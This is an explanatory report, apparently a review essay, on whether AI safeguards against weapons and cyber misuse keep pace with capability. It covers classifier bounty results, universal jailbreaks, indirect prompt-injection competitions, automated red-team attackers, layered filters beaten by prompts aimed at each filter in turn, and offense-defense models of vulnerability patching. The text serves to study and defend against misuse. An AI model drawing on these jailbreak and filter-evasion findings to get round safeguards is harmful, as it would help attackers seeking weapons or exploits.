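| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The drop in cost is the most certain of these results. Anthropic estimates that the final design would add only about 1% to the cost of running one of its larger models.

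The gain in robustness is harder to judge because so few vulnerabilities were found. If attackers had kept succeeding at the same rate as against the first design, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Still, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours of attempts, whereas four of the vulnerabilities in the first design were universal and took an average of 27 hours to find. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

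Anthropic also reports that refusals fell 87%, from the 2025 figure of 0.38% to 0.05% with the new system. When Cunningham and colleagues measured the older design again, it refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the fall about a third. Either way, the final system refuses roughly one request in 2,000.

Almost all of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses is limited and that developers differ widely in how much they disclose.

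### Monitoring accounts over time

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a system that summarises each interaction and then analyses an account's summaries together. This can reveal misuse such as an automated propaganda campaign, even if each message looks ordinary. Investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity and compare accounts with outside information about known attackers. The company can then warn the user or close the account. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to write malware, the company can also add instructions mid-conversation to steer the model's answer.

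Monitoring often comes too late to prevent the first harmful answer. A banned user may return under another name, so companies also have to detect fraudulent accounts. Investigations also take time. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that conducts them with little or no human involvement, starting with suspected cyberattacks.

Anthropic published a report in September 2026 on misuse cases from the previous nine months. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted the attempts and used them to strengthen its defences. The cases show that monitoring can work, but not how often it does, because a company can only report the misuse it has noticed.

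### Deciding who may use what

Trusted access lets a developer consider who is making a request as well as what they are asking for. OpenAI vets applicants to its programme for security work, and its classifiers block fewer requests from the people it approves.

| Level of access | Intended work |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards | General use and software development |
| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Most defensive security, such as analysing malware and checking repairs |
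| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and other specialised tests |

OpenAI illustrates the access levels with a request for a working demonstration of a published software flaw, which a defender might use to test a fix. The standard model refuses or offers safer help, such as a tool that finds affected versions of the software. The same model writes the demonstration for users with trusted access. If they then ask it to run the demonstration on a live system, it declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber runs it.

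Approved users still face limits. At the middle level, safeguards block password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. At the most permissive level, OpenAI relies more on stronger identity checks, monitoring and agreed limits on use.

An approved account is valuable to a thief, and a vetted employee may turn out to be dishonest. Since June 2026, OpenAI has therefore required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant login protection. This makes theft harder but does little about the dishonest employee, who has to be caught by monitoring.

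### Testing before release

Before releasing a model, a developer tests what it could do for an attacker and how well its safeguards hold. If the tests suggest the model could enable extreme harm without further protection, the developer adds safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sets out this process for biology. Less extreme risks can change a release too. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets its models operate a computer, it found that the tool could help people produce and spread spam. Before launch, the company added new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

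Since later scaffolds can bring out more of a model's ability, the tests need repeating after release.

### Why restrictions may gain from capability

Supporters argue that work on safeguards is more effective when developers can use better models to build them. They do not have to claim that a more capable model resists misuse by itself, and AISI has seen no strong evidence that it does.

Better models should judge more accurately what a request is for. A crude filter reacts to the name of a toxin, while a capable model can tell a question about treating poisoning from one about producing the poison. In Pathmanathan and Huang's experiments, larger teacher models gave fewer harmful answers when they were given the policy. However, the student models they taught were not always safer than those taught by smaller teachers.

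The evidence for classifiers is stronger. Sharma and colleagues trained them from models of five sizes on the same amount of data and found that larger models caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms. Larger request classifiers were also better at detecting unfamiliar attacks. More training data helped too, and capable models can write that data.

A large classifier is expensive to run on every request, so developers prefer small ones. The guarded model may then be able to process requests that its classifier can't interpret. AISI warns that a more capable system may be easier to attack if its defences don't improve with it. A probe partly addresses this problem because it uses the guarded model's own internal activity. It also makes different mistakes from an external classifier, and Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the two caught more attacks than either did alone.

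Capable models can also take over much of the testing. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reports that it built an automated attacker and compared it with people in its bug bounties, using eight questions and three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. The automated attacker matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties had run for weeks or months. A developer can therefore test each new classifier quickly and train the next one on the attacks that succeed.

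Automated testing is dual use, since an attacker with a comparable model could build a similar testing system. But the developer can run its tests in private. An outsider has to send large numbers of suspicious requests through accounts that the developer monitors, and may lose those accounts before finding anything.

The developer of a hosted model can fix it for every user at once, without anyone installing anything. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, the developer can add examples of it to the training data, or add a subject to the constitution, and then retrain the classifier. A universal jailbreak that took weeks to find may stop working soon after the developer learns of it, so detecting attacks quickly matters as much as fixing them quickly.

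### Legitimate requests that look harmful

Defenders and attackers may send identical requests, and even a skilful reader cannot tell these apart from the text alone. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September report in which someone wanted help with a grant application. The proposed work would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to affect how easily it is transmitted and how well it evades the immune system. Anthropic blocked the request, but scientists write grant applications all the time, and research of this kind has serious supporters.

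This is the main reason for vetting users as well as requests. OpenAI's example of the published flaw shows that the same request can get different answers depending on who sends it. Vetting can establish that a qualified scientist works at a recognised laboratory, but it cannot settle whether they should do a particular experiment. That judgement remains with the institutions that already oversee such research.

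AISI finds that misuse may be easier to block without harming useful work when the capability involved has few benign applications. A developer can refuse detailed help with enhancing a dangerous virus and affect rather few people, but refusing to analyse software flaws would affect a large profession. Restrictions on cyber misuse therefore depend much more on trusted access.

### Covering every route

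Defenders have to protect every route to a harmful answer because an attacker needs only one. Developers therefore combine safeguards, a strategy that the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence-in-depth. If three safeguards each missed 10% of attacks, and their failures were independent, only 0.1% of attacks would pass all three.

Layers of protection do not fail entirely independently of one another. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes tests in which prompts that targeted each filter in turn got past layered protections. Extra layers help most when they use different information, as a probe, a classifier and a record of the account's past behaviour do. In a sample of attacks from the first Constitutional Classifiers test, refusal training reduced the success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding the request classifier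 cut it to 2%, and adding the answer classifier cut it to 0.5%.

AISI's independent tests also suggest that added layers of safeguards make attacks take longer. Its experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. However, by late 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

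An attacker may also need to succeed more than once, because making a biological or chemical weapon takes many steps and someone without expertise needs reliable help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful participant, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps and needed all ten, the attempt would succeed about 0.6% of the time. Repeated attempts and partial answers would raise that figure. Universal jailbreaks would raise it most, which is why developers concentrate on preventing them.

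A safeguard can be worth having even if someone eventually breaks it. AISI argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems can create an adaptation buffer, a period before attackers gain the same capability. During that period, defenders can use the capability to find and fix flaws in their software, and governments can prepare for attackers to have it.

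## The case that capability alone does not decide the matter

The arguments so far have been about whether a model's capability or its safeguards are improving faster. Other researchers think this comparison leaves out the deciding factor, though they disagree about what it is. Some point to the effort developers put into protection, some to the circumstances in which people use a model, and some to whether attackers or defenders gain more when both have better tools.

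### How much developers invest

After two years of testing leading systems, AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that developers put into building, testing and deploying them. In one public competition, differences in capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

The clearest support comes from a single model, in which AISI's experts needed much longer to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds of misuse. Some safeguards, such as additional monitoring models, cover only one kind of request, so a developer can protect one subject well and leave others exposed. Protection also varies widely between companies, which AISI attributes mostly to how much each one spent on its defences and which products it chose to protect best.

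In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, the public version, has classifiers that pass requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, which went to vetted defenders, is according to Anthropic the same model without the cyber safeguards. At the start of that month, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. Anthropic had had a model of roughly this capability since April, but was waiting for strong enough safeguards before a public release.

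The effort view's link to investment is partly an inference, because AISI timed its own attacks and did not audit companies' budgets. A more serious objection is that the effort a developer needs grows with capability. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it decided that this might no longer be enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific work, and it restricted most of biology and chemistry. If each new model makes more subjects hazardous, capability still determines how much effort protection takes.

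Supporters of the effort view can accept this and reply that developers still choose whether to make the effort, which is why equally capable models can be so unequally protected. But then every developer with a dangerous model has to choose to protect it. AISI notes that the cost of building a system with a given capability has historically fallen quickly, so more developers will be able to build one, and it will be very difficult to ensure that all of them protect it.

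### Who is asking, and for what

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to determine whether its output will do harm. Their main example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to steal passwords or install malware. A phishing email may contain only a reminder of a close deadline and a request to open an attachment. The harm comes from the attachment, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A developer would therefore have to block the model from writing any emails to keep it from writing phishing emails.

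Narayanan and Kapoor find the same difficulty elsewhere. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about ordinary bioengineering. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content had 50 times the impact of false content, so even a model that never wrote a false sentence could be used in a disinformation campaign.

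Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences to be outside the model, at the places where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also see value in monitoring accounts over time, and they support training models to refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user intends.

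*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's blanket claim that safety is not a property of the model. Cullen argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others don't, so people have to decide case by case. Narayanan and Kapoor's own treatment of sexual images made without the subject's consent supports this view. A model can't detect whether the person consented, but many developers block all nude images anyway because they lose little by doing so, which would not be true of blocking all emails.

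More capable systems may also have access to more of the context. A chatbot that drafts an email has only the email, but an agent that carries out a whole attack has details of the target, the stolen passwords and the files it copies. Supporters of the context view can answer that even this agent can't verify permission, such as whether a bank has really hired the user to test its network.

Capability still affects how dangerous a given context is. Two years before Mythos Preview, Narayanan and Kapoor thought open models added little risk when used to automate searches for software flaws. The same attackers can do much more with a model that also writes the exploits.

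Narayanan and Kapoor also report that security specialists have generally concluded it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them. Whether this remains true as the tools improve depends on who gains more from them, attackers or defenders.

### When attackers and defenders both improve

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their models concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers do not. Suppose a program has N flaws, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. If attackers spend A and defenders spend D, the expected number of zero-days is

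S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attackers find, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defenders miss. The formula assumes that the two sides search independently, that nobody adds new flaws, and that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort until there are none left to find.

Now let both sides improve together, so that each finds any given flaw with probability x and the defenders immediately fix what they find. Attackers find N·x flaws, and defenders miss a share 1 − x of those. The number attackers can use is

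N·x(1 − x)

The table gives an invented illustration with 100 flaws.

| Chance x that each side finds a flaw | Flaws attackers find | Share defenders miss | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70% | 21 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 30% | 21 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% | 1 |

Suppose attackers and defenders each independently find a share x of the flaws in a piece of software, and defenders fix the ones they find. Attackers can then use the flaws that only they found, which are x(1 − x) of the total. Better AI tools raise x for both sides. When x rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the usable share grows from 9% to 21%, because defenders still miss most of what attackers find. When x rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the usable share falls from 21% to 9%, because defenders have fixed most of those flaws. If we know only that models have become more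 capable, we can't say which side has gained.

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions. An army with few troops leaves gaps in its line, which a larger enemy force can exploit. With enough troops on both sides, the defender can cover the whole front. Missile defence probably works differently. Some interceptors miss, and a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of them, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many get through. Defenders gain the later advantage only if they can cover everything.

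Even where that is possible, defenders may need to cover almost every flaw, because one can be enough for an attacker. In the illustration with 100 flaws, when each side has a 99% chance of finding any given flaw (x = 0.99), attackers still have about a 63% chance of at least one usable flaw. To bring that below 10%, x would have to be about 0.999.

### What breaks the result

The most important assumption is that defenders fix every flaw they find before an attacker can use it. Suppose they fix only a fraction p in time. The number of usable flaws becomes

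N·x(1 − p·x)

This peaks at x = 1/(2p). If defenders fix 80% of their finds in time, the peak moves from 0.5 to 0.625. If they fix half or fewer, there is no peak, and every improvement in the tools gives attackers more usable flaws until both sides find everything.

Programmers also keep adding flaws, so defenders have to find them faster than new ones arrive. According to Anthropic's June announcement, many organisations with access to Mythos Preview use the model to check software before release, which stops some flaws from reaching users.

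Unequal access changes the result more directly. Suppose software has N flaws, attackers find each one with probability a, and defenders find each one with probability d and fix everything they find. Attackers can then use N·a(1 − d) flaws on average. With 100 flaws, a at 0.2 and d at 0.8, they can use 4. If attackers have the better tools and the two probabilities are swapped, they can use 64. This is the case for giving a powerful cyber model to defenders first.

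Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human searchers do. This helps defenders, because attackers will more often find flaws that someone has already fixed. It also makes slow repairs more dangerous, because attackers are more likely to find a known flaw before defenders fix it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the normal time between reporting a flaw and publishing it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, attributes the change to the greater chance that someone else will find the same flaw. A shorter deadline pushes developers to act sooner, but those who miss it may have to defend software whose flaws are public.

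The illustration has no good equivalent in biology. A software company can write one repair and send it to every copy of a program, but nobody can fix a weakness in the human immune system that way. Scientists have to develop and test a vaccine, manufacturers have to make it, and health workers have to give it to people one at a time. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Until someone shows how defenders could cover most of the possible attacks, there is little reason to expect them to gain the later advantage that the software model predicts.

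### Project Glasswing as a test

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software before any general release. The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations had access at first, and Anthropic added roughly 150 more in June.

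Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month. Several said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with the older Opus 4.6.

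Open-source projects, where volunteers often do the work, fixed bugs much more slowly. Anthropic scanned many of these projects itself and published a running count. The May figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the November figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026).

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
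|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Finding flaws is clearly no longer the slow step. By November, outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes. In May, the company said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes flaws that nobody had patched.

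The security company VulnCheck takes a harsher view. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of findings. Between early September and early November, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings, while the number of fixes in the list rose by 15. VulnCheck also noted that duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600, and took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that describes the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings, which doesn't support that reading.

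Both counts omit flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products, because outsiders can measure only the open-source work (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026). The denominator of the 12% figure is also uncertain, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers without an outside firm's review, and some will be false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related Anthropic scanning service. Many other reports were too recent for maintainers to have fixed the flaws.

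Subject to those reservations, if open-source maintainers fix about 12% of the flaws they know about in time, p is 0.12, far below the 0.5 that defenders need for better tools ever to reduce the number of usable flaws. Even three times that share would be too low. Mozilla's p for the flaws it found was close to 1. In the first three weeks of an Anthropic scanning product that used a weaker model, Opus 4.7, businesses patched over 2,100 flaws with it, which Anthropic attributes largely to their fixing their own code. The same advance in AI can therefore favour defenders at a well-staffed company and attackers in software that a few volunteers maintain.

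A patch also has to reach users. The dashboard counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix, though many machines may not have installed it. The test on Windows patches suggests that those machines can be in more danger after the fix is released than before.

Restricted access has so far given defenders time to catch up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that defenders can find 80% of 100 flaws and attackers 10%. If defenders fix 12% of the flaws they find, attackers can use about 9. If attackers then get equally good tools, they can use about 72. Had defenders fixed 90% of their finds during the delay, attackers could use only about 22. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers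 would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme had about 200 participants at the time.

In August, a monthly analysis by the security company Brinqa found that discoveries of flaws had risen sharply during the year without a matching rise in zero-day attacks. This is consistent with defenders having had better tools than attackers, though attackers may also have had enough old flaws to use.

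The best objection to the attack-defence view is that nobody knows N. Without it we can't calculate x or tell which side of the peak a program is on, so almost any set of results would fit the model. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) gives one possible stand-in for x. On CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, models rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. If x had risen from 0.2 to 0.85 in real software, it would have passed the peak, and usable flaws would have fallen from 16 in 100 to about 13. But the flaws in a test like this are already known, and unknown flaws are probably harder to find.

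A supporter can reply that the overlap between separate searches gives an estimate without knowing N. If one team finds 50 flaws and a second team, working independently, finds 5 of those, the second team's chance of finding a flaw is about 10%. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite earlier research suggesting that such overlap was low when people did most of the searching, which would put software on the rising side of the curve. Greater overlap now could mean that both sides are finding a larger share of all flaws, or only that they are using similar models and missing the same flaws. Researchers would have to compare searches by models from different developers to tell which.

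## Whether more capable models resist misuse better of their own accord

If more capable models resisted misuse better without extra work from their developers, part of the danger would shrink as models improved. This is plausible because a more capable model should be better at following its developer's rules and at working out what a user is really after. But it also follows instructions more closely, including an attacker's, and can understand requests phrased in ways that would confuse a weaker model, which could make it easier to misuse.

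Models decline requests only because developers train them to, so the question is whether the same amount of safety work produces more resistance to misuse in a more capable model. Most studies instead measure whether the more capable models on the market are harder to attack, but those models also differ in how much safety work went into them.

### A competition and a weak correlation

AISI compared models' capability with their resistance to misuse, using attacks from a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition, in which almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make 22 models break their rules in 44 simulated jobs. In one job, a medical assistant had to keep other patients' records private. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than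 62,000 succeeded, including at least one against every model in every job.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks, at most five for each pairing of model and job, and ran them against 19 models. AISI plotted the average success rate against each model's score on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, and found an R² of 0.097.

R² measures how much a fitted line improves on simply guessing the average for every model:

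R² = 1 − (squared errors around the line) / (squared errors around the average)

R² is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts attack success no better than the average does. A value of 0.097 means that differences in GPQA score account for 9.7% of the variance in attack success. Suppose models' attack success rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points. Predicting each rate from the model's GPQA score would reduce the typical error only to about 9.5 points.

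More capable models were somewhat less vulnerable, but the trend was weak. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini differed substantially in resistance despite being about equally capable. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly more capable, but it was not proportionately harder to attack.

### Why a low R² does not settle the matter

Nineteen models is a small sample. If AISI plotted all of them, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.67, which would mean more capable models are substantially more resistant to misuse, to +0.17, which would mean they are slightly less resistant. At −0.67, capability would explain about 45% of the variation in resistance (R² ≈ 0.45). The data therefore rule out the possibility that capability explains nearly all of the variation, but they are compatible with a moderate effect.

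The competition also mixed direct attacks, in which the user asked for something forbidden, with indirect ones, in which the attacker hid instructions in material, such as a web page, that the model would read while working for somebody else. The indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time, against 5.7% for the direct ones. Indirect attacks matter a great deal for the security of AI agents, but a person who wants help with a weapon is making a direct request. Even the direct requests ranged from scams to copyrighted text, so the average is weak evidence about biology or any other single hazard.

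Attacks also work best against the model they were written for. Two of the 19 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, had not been in the competition and so faced no attacks tailored to them, which probably made them look more resistant than they were. All 19 models are now several generations old.

The most serious problem is that developers differ in how much effort they put into preventing misuse, which can hide a real benefit of greater capability. In this invented example, two companies each offer three models.

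| Invented example | Science scores | Share of attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Company that does little safety work | 60, 70, 80 | 50%, 45%, 40% |
| Company that does a lot of safety work | 50, 60, 70 | 25%, 20%, 15% |

Within each company, the attack success rate fell by 5 points for every 10-point gain on the science test. But a line fitted to all six models makes the more capable ones look more vulnerable, with an R² of only 0.05. Comparing models across companies can also make capability appear to reduce misuse when it has no effect, if the companies with the strongest models spend the most on safety.

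In a later Gray Swan competition, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success was almost identical, at −0.31. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, this time using only indirect attacks. With so few models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 30% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi. The paper concludes that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability.

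### Comparing models from the same developer

Comparing models from the same company controls better for differences in safety work, though a company may still protect its flagship better than its cheaper models. In the later competition, Anthropic's more capable Claude 4.5 models resisted attacks better. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus, the most capable, 1.0% against Sonnet and 1.3% against Haiku, the smallest, even though Haiku was the only one of the three that reasoned at length before answering. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more resistant than its older Nova 1 Premier.

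A test of three newer Anthropic models found no such order. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports automated attacks based on 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The success rate was 5.76% against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5, and 8.19% against Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1.

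The result also depended on the kind of attack. Among the prompts each model answered, one kind succeeded at similar rates against all three, between 9.7% and 12.1%, while the success rate of another ranged from 0.7% to 9.5%. A researcher who had used only the first kind would have concluded that the three models were about equally resistant.

### When attackers get better models too

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict the weak correlations. The researchers had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings and found that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Their curve relating a target's capability to its vulnerability has an R² of 0.83, far above AISI's 0.097.

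Some of the difference comes from the choice of models. The 29 targets ranged from a one-billion-parameter Llama model to OpenAI's o3, and a trend is easier to see over that range than among leading models alone. Panfilov and colleagues also gave every target the same safety instructions, which removed one difference between developers. They calculated the 0.83 without four early Llama models that resisted attack much better than their capability predicted. They attribute this resistance to heavy safety tuning, so leaving those models out removed some of the clearest evidence that developers' safety efforts matter.

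An older paper, *Safetywashing* (2024), also supports the hopeful view. It analysed safety tests across dozens of models and found that more capable models resisted human-like attacks better. Panfilov and colleagues credit it as the first work to quantify the link between capability and jailbreaks.

If a model's protection depends on how capable it is relative to its attackers, it can lose that protection without changing. A company may offer the same model for a year or more, while attackers can switch to a stronger one whenever they get access to it. Because open-weight models are less than a year behind the most capable models, a model that was well ahead of its attackers at release may be level with them before the company retires it. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success rises almost in proportion to their capability. They predict that human attackers, whose abilities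 stay roughly fixed, will become less effective against future models, though this is less reassuring if those attackers have models to help them.

Even if greater capability makes attacks rarer, each successful attack on a stronger model is more useful to the attacker. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how much worse Anthropic's models performed after a jailbreak. The small Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its test performance, while Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%.

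### Model size

Researchers often use parameter count as a rough proxy for capability. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested seven small open models and found that attacks tended to succeed less often on the larger ones. The rank correlation between size and attack success was −0.64, where −1 would mean that every larger model was more resistant than every smaller one. With only seven models, this falls short of the roughly −0.79 needed for statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

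Attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 18.4% against a Llama model with 8 billion, and 62.0% against a Mistral model with 7 billion. The success rates differed much more between the similarly sized Llama and Mistral models than between the two Llama models, which were quite different in size.

The trend almost vanishes among larger models. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested ten models from eight companies with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. Success rates ranged from 42% to 100%, and their rank correlation with model size was −0.12, which is indistinguishable from zero.

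Size can even be a disadvantage. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that larger models were more vulnerable to some automated attacks. The GPT models deteriorated less with size than the DeepSeek ones, probably because their safety training was more thorough, and the paper concludes that safety training has to grow along with the model. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that the smallest model in each family was the most resistant to one kind of attack that interferes with a model's reasoning. But Panfilov and colleagues cite preliminary work by Howe and others in which a different automated attack succeeded less often against larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family. The effect of size evidently varies with the attack, so a single correlation can't describe it well.

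### Longer reasoning

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them do so for longer. Researchers can therefore change how long one model reasons without changing its training, which makes for a cleaner experiment than comparing different models.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, against adversarial attacks without training the models to resist them. For many kinds of attack, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, though there were important exceptions.

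Later results are mixed. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* found that extended reasoning made one model substantially more resistant. In the first Gray Swan competition, it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and made almost no difference to o3-mini. When the organisers of the second competition reran the successful attacks, 30% worked against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. That gap probably understates the benefit of reasoning, because competitors had written some of those attacks for the reasoning version. However, the two versions may also differ in training.

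*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for the mixed results. The researchers tested models that process both images and text and had received little or no, moderate, or extensive training against attacks. Longer reasoning helped most when this training had already made the model robust, and model size didn't explain the pattern. When the researchers weakened the attacks, so that the altered images were closer to what the less robust models had seen in training, reasoning began to help those models too. If the same holds for misuse, longer reasoning strengthens the protection that earlier safety work provides but adds little without it.

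*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that smaller open reasoning models got better at resisting hidden instructions and attempts to extract confidential text when they reasoned for longer. But if attackers could read the reasoning, more of it made the models less secure. The operator of a hosted service can hide the reasoning, although someone running an open-weight model can read all of it and also cut it short.

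Reasoning time is therefore not a clear example of resistance that comes with capability. The ability to reason well is part of the model's capability, but whoever runs the model decides how much reasoning it does and pays for it on every request. For a hosted model, providing that reasoning time is arguably another form of developer effort.

### The picture in late 2026

The newest models still differ widely in how well they resist misuse. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists, for 54 models, the chance that a single attack seeking help with biological or chemical weapons gets past the model's safeguards. These are the figures for three models it tested in November 2026.

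| Model | Biological attempts that succeed | Chemical attempts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 6.2% | 5.7% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 24 for an even chance of jailbreaking GPT-6.2 Astra on a biological request, and about 11 for Gemini 4 Neon. The two OpenAI models are closer to each other than either is to Google's. In Gray Swan's public challenge later that month, attack success rates across 24 models ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

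These figures are much more relevant to misuse than the 2025 competition's results, because they cover specific weapons-related requests. However, they measure how well a model's safeguards hold, which depends on the developer's work as well as the model's capability. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon could come from either.

The same difficulty affects Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), which introduces a Safety Index based on five evaluations and plots it against the company's measure of intelligence. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This fairly represents what an attacker would face, but the strongest models are mostly proprietary, so the plot could show safety rising with intelligence simply because those models were tested with more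 protection.

The index also combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, giving more weight to refusal. If two models each refuse 90% of harmful requests, but one answers 70% of harmless requests and the other 95%, the second scores higher although it resists misuse no better. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem in a separate plot of refusal rate against intelligence, but the difference in protection remains.

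For now, the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Requests with both good and bad uses are harder to judge, and a more capable model's better understanding of intent might help most with these.

### Holding effort constant

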